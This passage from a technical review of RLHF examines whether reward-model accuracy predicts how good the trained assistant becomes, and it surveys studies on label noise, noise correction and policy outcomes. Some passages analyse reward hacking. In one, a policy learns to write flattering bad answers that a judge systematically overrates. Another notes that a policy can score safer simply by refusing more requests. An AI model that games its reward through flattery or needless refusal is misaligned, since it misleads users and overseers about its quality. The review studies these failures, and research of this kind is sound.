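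The accuracy ranking also fails to match the policy ranking on the helpfulness prompts, which are the closest to ordinary assistant use. There, Starling-7B was more accurate than Pythia (79.5% against 71.4%), but the policy trained against Pythia got the higher average score from the larger reward model that Liu and colleagues used as an automatic grader. Beaver ranked only 25% of helpfulness pairs correctly, far below chance, yet the policy trained against it beat the dataset's answers twice as often as it lost to them. Since this comparison is not with Alpaca-7B before training, it doesn't show whether PPO against Beaver helped or hurt.

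In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues changed only the labels and pairs. They trained policies on the original and the cleaned data using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The cleaned data gave better average scores, at −9.4 instead of −10.1 for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and −9.0 instead of −9.3 for LLaMA-7B. The scores came from Starling-34B, a reward model trained on AI preferences, so it may favor some of the same qualities in responses as GPT-4.

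### Does benchmark accuracy predict what people prefer?

Frick, Li and colleagues tested the view with far more human judgement in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models. To find out which benchmark measures predict a good assistant, they trained nine assistants that differed only in the reward model.

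Each assistant began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The preferred answer was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected answer was one at a randomly chosen rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. Frick and colleagues trained on these pairs with DPO, put the assistants on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes.

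The best assistant scored 1216, the worst 1172 and the starting model 1178, each give or take about 10 points. On the usual Elo scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst assistants means the best would win about 56% of decided votes against the worst. Four of the nine assistants scored slightly below the starting model, within the margin of error, so whether the training improved the model depended on the choice of reward model.

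Accuracy on the human votes predicted these scores better than any other measure, and the benchmark as a whole reached a correlation of 0.77. Measures of whether a reward model could rank 20 well-known chat models in the right order had almost no predictive value. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy works better because it is measured on individual pairs. They also found that a reward model's performance in its weakest prompt categories predicted the outcome better than its average performance, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

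This is the best evidence for the view on open-ended chat, because people judged the finished assistants. But with only nine reward models, the correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures inflates it. The training method also matters. The reward model only selects answers here, so the size of its score gaps has no effect, and the experiment is closer to best-of-16 than to PPO.

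In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied selection with many more reward models. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not appeared in other benchmarks.

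Malik and colleagues then had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet gone through preference training. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their chosen answers across seven tests, which is too strong to be chance with that many models. However, only one of the tests, AlpacaEval 2, measures open-ended chat, and the other six have checkable answers. They also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. When they tried stronger ones, more of the 16 answers were right to begin with, so the reward model's choice made less difference.

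### Correcting the noise as a test

If the reward model's accuracy determines how good the assistant is, removing noise from the same training data should give a better assistant. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try this in *CleanRM* with labels on single answers, such as users' likes. They argue that the chance of a wrong label differs from answer to answer. For example, annotators will nearly always notice that a reply booked the wrong meeting time, but they may disagree over whether a practical reply is better than a sympathetic one.

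A small network estimates two noise rates for each answer: $\mu$, the chance that a good answer is labeled "bad", and $\nu$, the chance that a bad answer is labeled "good". These rates can't be estimated from noisy labels alone, so Pan and colleagues also use a small set of clean labels. They adjust the network until the noisy labels, once corrected with its estimates, match the pattern of clean labels on similar answers.

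The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. Let $\ell_1$ be the ordinary loss for a "good" label and $\ell_0$ the loss for a "bad" one. The corrected losses for answers with each label are

$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1-\mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu},\qquad \tilde\ell_0=\frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0-\nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

Suppose $\mu=0.1$ and $\nu=0.3$. A good answer then gets the loss $(0.7\,\ell_1-0.1\,\ell_0)/0.6$ nine times in ten and $(0.9\,\ell_0-0.3\,\ell_1)/0.6$ once in ten. The average is $\ell_1$, the loss a correct label would have given. So if the estimated rates are right, the errors cancel over many examples.

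Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and corrupting the rest at rates that varied from answer to answer. They used $R^2$ to measure how well the reward model predicted clean test labels. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On HelpSteer, a helpfulness dataset, ordinary training scored −0.19, worse than always predicting the average, and CleanRM scored 0.34. Using a single noise rate for every answer scored 0.10, so estimating the rates separately added 0.24. CleanRM's gains over ordinary training were smaller on UltraFeedback (0.38 to 0.48) and on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF (0.65 to 0.80).

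To test whether better reward models gave better policies, researchers trained six reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, one with ordinary training and five with different noise corrections, and used each to train two policies with GRPO. The results fit the view closely. For both policies, ranking the six results on any of the three tests gave the same order as ranking the reward models by $R^2$. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, for example, the HarmBench score rose from 0.67 with the ordinary reward model to 0.79 with CleanRM.

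But these scores measure only safety. Pan and colleagues did not measure the helpfulness of the trained policies, and a policy can often become safer by refusing more requests, which would make it a worse assistant. They also improved their reward models for helpfulness but did not train policies on them.

In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025; first released in 2024) leave the reward model unchanged and discard the answers it scores least reliably. The idea came from an experiment in which they had a policy write ten programs for each of 164 programming problems, grouped programs with similar reward scores and checked how many in each group were correct. The success rate was consistent across batches of samples for programs with very high or very low scores, but varied much more for those with middling scores.

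PF-PPO samples several answers to a prompt, ranks them by reward and trains mainly on the highest- and lowest-ranked. One version keeps the top-ranked and bottom-ranked answers with equal probability. Another keeps the top-ranked answer half the time and otherwise a random one of the rest. Before any reinforcement learning, the first version raised the $R^2$ between group rewards and actual correctness from 0.886 to 0.952.

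Sampling more answers helps by itself, so the fair baseline is PPO on all the sampled answers. Against that baseline, the best-and-random version raised the share of problems solved from 80.2% to 82.9% on HumanEval's 164 problems and from 29.8% to 33.0% on 160 harder problems from LeetCode contests, a gain of four or five problems on each. A version that kept only the highest-scoring answer solved 75.8% of HumanEval, which was worse than ordinary PPO. Picking the top answer is the right way to select with a reward model, but reinforcement learning also needs poor answers to learn from.

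Zhang, Shen and colleagues later tried the method on a wider range of tasks. Accuracy on instruction following rose by 1.7 points to 49.6%, on a test of 1,525 items with a sampling error of about 1.3 points, and accuracy on code did not improve. All these tasks had automatic checks, so the results are weak evidence about the quality of essays or advice. It is also unclear how much of the earlier gain on code came from more accurate scores. Keeping the best and worst answers removes unreliable scores, but it also widens the gap between the remaining scores, which can speed up learning even if they are no more accurate.

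### From selection to reinforcement learning

The main objection is that accuracy correlates less strongly with results when the developer trains the policy with reinforcement learning than when the developer selects among its answers. Part of the evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* itself, in which Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The selection and PPO columns below use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

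| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different lineage or training prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

Very low accuracy clearly hurts the policy. The worst reward model, which Malik and colleagues trained on reversed preferences, lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Above a reward model score of about 50, more accuracy made no visible difference among the nine matched reward models. The least accurate of them produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the most accurate produced one that scored 59.8. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any decline late in training and may make the reward models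 look more alike than they are.

Among the five mismatched reward models, higher benchmark scores went with worse policies. The highest-scoring reward model overall, at 72.9, was in this group and barely improved the policy, which finished at 54.5. A developer who chose a reward model by benchmark score alone would therefore have got one of the worst assistants. Across the 14 reward models that remain after excluding the three deliberately poor ones, the correlation between benchmark score and result is about 0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO. The negative correlation comes from the mismatched group and doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

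*R-Align* (2026) also found a weak link for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning. Their accuracy on three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the policies trained against them. All the reward models scored between 73% and 76% on one of those benchmarks, and a correlation over such a narrow range is bound to be unstable. In the maths experiments by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, the policy trained with an exact answer-checker even did slightly worse than the one trained with a learned reward model.

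Defenders of accuracy can reply that the benchmarks measured it off-policy, on answers that the policy being trained did not write, while the accuracy that matters in reinforcement learning is on-policy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. They also found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually had to change less, as measured by KL divergence, to reach a given gold reward.

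The results from Frick and colleagues support this reply. Across their nine reward models, accuracy on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes that the assistants received, while accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes had a strong positive correlation. The Chatbot Arena benchmark and the final test drew on users of the same website, so the benchmark captured what those voters liked, including their taste in style. The correlation fell slightly when Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) similarly reports that a benchmark built around individual users' preferences predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than general benchmarks do.

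Checking the reward model's reasoning as well as its verdict may also help. The correlations in *R-Align* rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when the score also included whether the reasoning was sound. A verdict that prefers the right answer for a bad reason still counts as accurate, but the same reason may lead the reward model to misjudge the next answer.

However, the reply doesn't fully explain the PPO results in *RewardBench 2*. The best-of-16 experiment used answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy that PPO started from, and the reward models built on a different Llama model were the best of the 17 at choosing among those answers. These reward models could evidently score that policy's better answers higher, but PPO still gave poor results with them. Either their accuracy fell as training changed the policy's answers, or reinforcement learning depends on something in the scores besides their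 order.

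## The view that training tolerates moderate noise

Malik and colleagues found that reward models of quite different accuracy trained almost equally good policies with PPO. One explanation is that reinforcement learning can tolerate a fair amount of error. Best-of-N depends on a single choice among a few answers, whereas a training run combines many thousands of scores, so mistakes in different directions can cancel. Lv and colleagues made this case for chat in 2025 with an experiment in which a 75% accurate reward model trained an assistant about as well as an 85% accurate one.

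### Why random errors can cancel

Take a reward $r$ that is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and reverse it with probability $e$. If $\tilde r$ is the reward that the policy receives, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = e + (1-2e)\,r.$$

A policy-gradient method moves the policy in the direction

$$g=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

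where $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the change to the network that makes answer $y$ more likely. Now put the noisy reward in place of $r$. The constant $e$ pushes every answer up equally, which has no effect because the probabilities must still add up to 1. What remains is $(1-2e)\,g$. The average update therefore keeps its direction but shrinks, to a fifth of its strength at a flip rate of 40%. Above 50%, training favours the bad answers.

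Individual updates scatter around this average, and the scatter does not shrink along with the signal. Averaging over $n$ answers reduces the scatter by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so if the signal is one fifth as strong, the policy needs about 25 times as many answers to follow it as reliably. In general, the number of answers needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$.

| Flip rate | Strength of average update | Answers needed, relative to no noise |
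|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, prove an upper bound of this form for Q-learning, an older method that estimates the value of each action. They first correct the rewards for known error rates, much as CleanRM corrects its training loss. At a flip rate of 40%, an observed 1 becomes 3 and an observed 0 becomes −2. A good answer then averages 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 and a bad one averages 0, which are their true rewards. But the two possible rewards are now 5 apart instead of 1, so restoring the signal's strength also amplifies the scatter, and the extra samples are still necessary.

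Chat training often has more samples than it needs. A run of 200 steps with 128 prompts per step and four answers per prompt scores 102,400 answers. By the formula, these are worth about 25,600 clean answers at a flip rate of 25% and about 4,100 at 40%. If the policy would have stopped improving after a few thousand clean answers, a noisy run can end up nearly as good as a clean one.

A KL penalty changes this, because noise weakens the reward but not the penalty. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that 10% of the policy's answers are good at the start and $\lambda$ is 0.25. Without noise, the best policy gives good answers 86% of the time. This falls to 55% with 20% flips and 20% with 40% flips, however long training lasts. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues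 (2025) prove a similar result for GRPO in *Noise-corrected GRPO*: at a fixed penalty, noise leads to a strictly worse end point, though one still better than the starting policy. A developer who knew the flip rate could lower $\lambda$ to compensate.

### Unequal error rates and errors that depend on the answer

Real judges rarely make both kinds of error equally often. If $\rho^+$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, the expected reward becomes

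$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r.$$

The factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ replaces $1-2e$. It equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which *Checking the Checkers* (2026) identifies as the Youden index, a standard measure of diagnostic tests. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noise mostly slows training when this index is above zero, but training stagnates or gets worse when the index is zero or below.

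Two judges with the same accuracy can have very different indices. The lenient and strict judges in the earlier example are both 80% accurate, but the lenient one leaves 39% of the signal and the strict one leaves 66%. By the sample-size formula, the lenient judge needs almost three times as many answers as the strict one.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so noise also shrinks the update by the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one, as El Mansouri and colleagues show. With 40% symmetric flips, the update keeps a fifth of its signal on a prompt where half the answers are good. It keeps only about an eighth where one answer in ten is good, because the flips make those rewards much more varied. Noise therefore weakens the signal most on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

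All of this assumes that the error rates depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good answers, 10% of ordinary bad answers and 90% of bad answers that flatter the user. If one bad answer in 20 is flattering, the overall false-positive rate is 14% and the index is 0.66, well above zero. But flattering bad answers earn the highest average reward, so the policy learns to write them. Once all its bad answers are flattering, the index is −0.10. As *Checking the Checkers* explains, a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

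A trained reward model repeats the same error whenever it scores the same answer, but its errors can still cancel because a policy seldom writes the same long answer twice. If the wrongly scored answers have nothing in common, the errors cancel across answers much as fresh random flips would. They don't cancel when those answers share a feature the policy can learn, such as length or flattery.

Results from El Mansouri and colleagues hint that real reward models violate the assumption. They estimated the error rates of two public reward models on maths answers and got indices of 0.46 and 0.59. The reward model with the higher index produced the worse policy in both comparisons. In one, that policy solved 53% of problems, compared with 64% for the other policy. However, some of the wrong answers used to estimate the error rates were correct answers that the researchers had altered, and reward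 models may misjudge a policy's own mistakes more or less often than these.

### Flipping whole prompts or single answers

The cancellation also depends on which rewards flip together. When all the rewards for a question flip at once, as in the maths experiments by Lv and colleagues, the policy update from that question keeps its full strength but goes in exactly the wrong direction, and only updates from other questions can cancel the error.

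At a flip rate of 40%, a batch of 128 questions contains about 51 reversed questions and 77 intact ones. By the binomial distribution, reversed questions outnumber intact ones in fewer than one batch in a hundred. Almost every update therefore favours good answers on balance, provided that what the policy learns from one question carries over to others. Otherwise, only training on the same question repeatedly could correct a reversal.

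When an experimenter flips each answer's reward separately, some of the errors cancel within a question, but the flips can also create differences between equally good answers. If four answers are all good and one reward is flipped, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. Flipping all four rewards would leave them equal, so GRPO would make no update. Separate flips resemble an LLM judge's inconsistent verdicts, while flipping every reward for a question is closer to a judge that has misread the request and gives higher scores to the answers that miss the point.

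El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each answer's reward separately, with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 40%, and a small model's accuracy on school maths fell from 74% to 62%. This contradicts Lv and colleagues, who expected separate flips to have minimal impact on final performance.

### The HelpSteer3 experiment

For chat answers, Lv and colleagues used their three HelpSteer3 reward models, which were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, instead of flipped rewards. They had built the models from Qwen-2.5-7B with 38,500 comparisons and measured their accuracy on 2,000 others. Each answer in a comparison was labelled 0 or 1, which discards the annotators' seven-level ratings and makes the label depend on the other answer in the pair, so a good answer gets a 0 if it is paired with a better one. Some of the measured errors may reflect this labelling rule rather than misjudged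 quality.

A separate copy of Qwen-2.5-7B was then trained with each reward model, using HelpSteer3 prompts and 200 steps of PPO. Most settings matched the maths runs, which sampled four answers per prompt and had no KL penalty, so the penalty should not affect the end point here. The policy had to think first about how to help the user, then write its reply between answer tags. The reward model scored only the reply, and the graders also saw only the reply.

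On 200 held-out prompts, GPT-4o preferred the assistant trained with the 85% accurate reward model to the one trained with the 75% accurate model by a net 4%, and to the one trained with the 65% accurate model by a net of about 25%. Three graduate students reached similar results. Lv and colleagues conclude that the noise tolerance they had seen in maths extends to open-ended tasks, though to a lesser degree, and that developers need not always use the most accurate reward model available.

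As a rough guide, the random-flip formula implies that the reward models with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy would leave 70%, 50% and 30% of the signal if their errors were random. About 100,000 scored answers would then be equivalent to 50,000, 26,000 and 9,000 clean ones. A policy whose progress slows after roughly the first 20,000 clean answers would lose little when accuracy drops from 85% to 75% and more when it drops from 75% to 65%, as Lv and colleagues found. But they measured accuracy on the dataset's answers, and the reward models may have been more or less accurate on the answers Qwen wrote during training.

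Lv and colleagues acknowledge that differences in score variance could also have caused the pattern. The best reward model's scores had almost three times the variance of the worst one's, and a reward model that scores every answer near 0.5 gives the policy little to learn from.

The confound comes from how the reward models were trained. Minimising squared error on 0-or-1 labels trains a model to output the probability that an answer is the better of its pair. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the model's accuracy equals 0.5 plus the average distance of its scores from 0.5. An accuracy of 65% then requires an average distance of 0.15, and 85% requires 0.35, so more accurate scores must be more spread out.

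Rescaling the scores after training would remove part of the problem. Stretching the 65% model's scores away from 0.5 by a factor of 1.7 would give them the same variance as the 85% model's without changing their order. If the assistant still came out much worse, lower accuracy would be the likelier cause. This control would be incomplete because Lv and colleagues calculated variance over a whole validation set, which mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Only the latter affect which answer the policy learns to prefer.

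### A bonus for phrases that accompany reasoning

Lv and colleagues also tried to make up for a poor reward model without improving it. They had earlier collected 40 phrases common in the outputs of a policy trained on maths, such as "We know that" and "First I need to". Rewarding these phrases alone, without checking any answers, made the maths policy perform nearly as well as under normal training for a time, but then its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room to answer.

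For chat, when the reward model scored a reply below 0.5, Lv and colleagues added a bonus for each of the phrases in the thinking that preceded it. Each phrase counted for 1/40 of a point, up to a total of 1, and they multiplied the total by 0.1, so ten phrases added 0.025. The bonus was meant to offset the low scores that the reward model had wrongly given to good answers. They didn't correct wrongly high scores because they had no reliable way to decide how much to deduct.

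With the bonus, the assistant trained on the 65% accurate reward model trailed the one trained on the 85% accurate reward model by 8% instead of 25%. In direct comparisons, assistants trained with the bonus beat those trained on the same reward model without it by a net margin of up to 30%. Score variance fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.189 for the best reward model and from 0.067 to 0.065 for the worst, so a wider spread of scores doesn't explain the improvement.

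This is fair evidence that the weak assistant had abilities that its reward model had failed to bring out but a crude additional signal could. It is much weaker evidence that the bonus corrected the reward model's errors, because the policy earned the bonus on any low-scoring reply whose thinking contained the phrases, including replies that deserved their low scores. The assistant trained on the 85% accurate reward model also improved with the bonus, but the 8% gap is between that assistant without the bonus and the weak assistant with it. The gap could be larger if both had the bonus.

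Lv and colleagues tried bonus weights between 0.1 and 1 and chose 0.1 because responses then became much longer, which they took as a sign of better reasoning. A test that rewarded only longer thinking would have shown whether the phrases themselves mattered.

### How much 200 comparisons can show

The claim that 75% accuracy is nearly as good as 85% depends on a net win rate of 4%. If $w$ and $l$ are the shares of wins and losses over $n$ prompts, the standard error of the net win rate is

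$$\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{n}}.$$

With 200 prompts and no ties, this comes to about 7 points. The table gives approximate 95% intervals under the same assumptions for every comparison.

| Comparison (first assistant's net lead) | Net win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 85% against 75% accuracy, 7B policy | +4 | −10 to +18 |
| 85% against 65% accuracy, 7B policy | +25 | +12 to +38 |
| 85% against 65% accuracy with bonus, 7B policy | +8 | −6 to +22 |
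| 85% against 75% accuracy, bonus on both, 3B policy | +5 | −9 to +19 |

The 4% lead is compatible with no difference or with a lead of 15 points, which most developers would consider large. It would take about 2,500 prompts for a true lead of 4 points to be twice its standard error. The 25% lead is too large to be due to sampling error, but the fall from 25% to 8% with the bonus is uncertain because the 17-point difference has a standard error of up to 10 points.

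The last row comes from the closest thing to a repeat within the study. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B failed to learn to reason on HelpSteer3 without the bonus, and its responses collapsed to a few tokens. It trained successfully once the bonus was added, and the 85% accurate reward model again had only a small advantage over the 75% accurate one. The two small leads average 4.5 points. The interval around that average would be about −5 to +14 if the leads were independent, but they aren't fully independent because both come from the same reward models. The human ratings don't narrow the interval much, since the students judged the same answers to the same prompts that GPT-4o did.

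These intervals account only for the choice of prompts, not for variation between training runs. Lv and colleagues mention no repeats or random seeds, so each assistant appears to come from a single run. They have not revised the preprint since posting it in May 2025.

Tolerance to noise also depends on the policy model. Lv and colleagues limit their conclusion to models with strong reasoning abilities, and they left Llama-3.1-8B out of the chat experiment because it had done poorly in maths even without noise. Qwen 2.5 may be unusually tolerant. The Interconnects newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes how that family can improve at maths even when the rewards are random. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a model tolerates noisy rewards mainly on tasks it was already well suited to, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement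 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that noisy data lowered maths accuracy by 8–10%.

### Later evidence from chat training

Nobody appears to have repeated the HelpSteer3 experiment with reward models of the same three accuracies. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented recipe for training a chat model, later tried HelpSteer3 prompts with a public 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The reward rose slowly, while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. *Rufus-Air* concluded that the reward model could not score these prompts reliably and switched to prompts from HH-RLHF. This shows that a respectable reward model can still do a poor job on the kind of prompt Lv and colleagues used, although it was one decision in a long recipe and not a controlled test of noise.

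The CleanRM experiments by Pan and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that moderate noise does little harm, at least for safety. Even one of the simpler noise corrections raised Qwen3-8B's score on the FFT safety test from 0.29 to 0.40, so the noise evidently had not cancelled out on its own.

Shang and colleagues ran the largest related experiment on chat prompts. They trained four small policies on about 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with each of 13 public reward models. They used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The reward model ArmoRM served as the gold standard, and the 13 models matched its labels 78% to 86% of the time. They also put the rewards in every batch on the same scale, which removes differences in overall spread like those in the HelpSteer3 experiment.

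They trained each combination three times to measure gold reward. For one run of each combination, a GPT model also compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on 500 prompts. The table shows the resulting win rates for five of the reward models.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 64.2% | 91.9% |
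| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 67.7% | 69.5% | 61.0% | 95.7% |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 82.8% | 70.4% | 0.9% | 62.8% | 19.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85.0% | 73.8% | 73.7% | 61.6% | 95.7% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 86.4% | 64.6% | 70.8% | 61.1% | 96.2% |

Twelve of the 13 reward models improved all four policies, and within this range higher accuracy brought no consistent benefit. The least accurate reward model outperformed the most accurate one with three of the four policies. With Llama-3.2-3B its advantage was 12 points, far more than the sampling error. This agrees with Lv and colleagues' finding that a reward model with accuracy in the high seventies can do about as well as one in the mid-eighties. The results don't show whether 65% accuracy would be enough, because none of the 13 was that inaccurate by ArmoRM's labels.

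The result partly depends on the gold standard. When Shang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B again with a Skywork reward model as the gold standard, higher accuracy did go with better results. Five other Skywork reward models, between 85% and 90% accurate, raised the gold reward by 0.50 to 0.53, while the least accurate reward model, at 74%, raised it by only 0.33. But the five come from the same family as the gold model and probably score responses similarly, so accuracy may not fully explain their larger gains.

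On prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the gains from most reward models were between 0.30 and 0.39, and the standard deviation across three runs was about 0.05. With only one run per reward model, two of these models could easily have been ranked in the wrong order.

The InternLM2 reward model is the exception to the general tolerance of noise. It was 82.8% accurate, higher than seven of the others, and it gave OLMo-2-1B the largest average gain in gold reward of all 13. Yet after Llama-3.2-1B was trained with it, that model's answers lost to those of the starting policy on 99% of prompts. Training with it also made Qwen3-1.7B much worse. On the WildChat prompts, the three Llama-3.2-1B runs had a standard deviation of 0.92, more than twice the best average gain from any reward model. A developer would have had no warning of these failures from the reward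 model's accuracy or from testing it only on OLMo-2-1B.

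## The view that accuracy is the wrong measure

By 2024, researchers had noticed that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. The damage that the InternLM2 reward model did to Llama-3.2-1B is an extreme case of this. Some of them concluded that ranking accuracy is the wrong measure, because it reflects only the order in which a reward model ranks answers, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are and which answers the policy tends to produce.

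### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models against reward models of varying accuracy and got the best results from moderately accurate ones. They used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with 3,853 training questions and 948 test questions. The language models were three sizes of T5, an older Google model family. Each reward model was built on Longformer, a network designed for long text, and judged either the relevance, factuality or completeness of an answer.

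Chen and colleagues varied reward model accuracy by training the models for different numbers of steps. They then ran PPO against these models, stopping a run if the KL divergence passed a threshold, and scored the policies at intervals with three separate reward models.

| Quality judged | Reward model training steps | Reward model accuracy | Accuracy of the grading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
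| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For relevance, completeness and factuality, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models cause the policy to overfit. They also found that on relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one. On factuality, their paper describes the rewards from the model that trained the best policy as less variable in one place and more variable in another.

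The evidence for a paradox is weak. The graders were less than one point more accurate than the best reward models they were checking, so the experiment had no clearly better standard of quality. Chen and colleagues also looked for the highest score across combinations of reward model accuracy and training length. Even if accuracy made no difference, the highest score would usually come from a reward model other than the most accurate one. With ten reward models, this would happen by chance nine times in ten.

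"Moderate accuracy" is also hard to interpret here. The least accurate factuality model, probably trained for only two steps, was right 64% of the time. A model that has learned almost nothing can score that well if about 64% of the labels are the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset and one reward model architecture, and that their results may not carry over to larger language models or to conversation.

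### Other weak links between accuracy and results

Two other studies from 2024 are better evidence. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) improved a reward model by making it larger and by adding training data. It then used PPO to train Tulu 2 13B, an open chat model, against each of four reward models. The "mix" reward models were trained on six preference datasets, and the others on UltraFeedback alone.

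| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best-of-N | AlpacaEval 2 win rate after PPO | Average of all tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 26.1% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | +7.3 | 25.7% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 26.7% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | +9.5 | 31.6% | 61.8 |

Adding data to the 13B reward model raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse on both measures. The two 70B reward models had nearly the same RewardBench score, yet their policies differed by 5 points on AlpacaEval 2, the test in the table closest to ordinary chat use. The choice of reward model therefore mattered for chat, but RewardBench scores did not show which of the two was the better choice.

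These four reward models differ in size and data as well as accuracy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) varied only the labels. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and optimised the same Llama model against each one with best-of-N and PPO. They also used each reward model as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising against the gold reward directly.

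The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to understate correlations of that size. But even with architecture and data held constant, accuracy explained only about 41% of the variation in the PPO results, compared with 57% for best-of-N (the squares of the ordinary correlations, 0.64 and 0.75). Reward models of similar accuracy could therefore produce quite different policies.

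Wen and colleagues also tested measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers, as defenders of accuracy propose. This raised the correlation between accuracy and results only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, and lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The quality of the compared answers mattered more. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when each test pair compared a high-quality answer with a middling one, presumably because PPO soon stops producing poor answers. Using more answers per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same annotation budget.

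Oddly, chat results after PPO correlated more strongly with accuracy on safety prompts (0.61) than with accuracy on ordinary chat prompts (0.35). Perhaps the ordinary chat pairs were so easy that they didn't separate the ten reward models well, since accuracy on harder chat prompts had a correlation of 0.50.

More recently, Shang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward across their 13 public reward models. It was below 0.4 for all four policies, even for versions of accuracy adjusted to ignore errors unlikely to do harm.

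### Why nearly equal scores slow training

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for these weak correlations. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$, they define the reward variance of a reward model as

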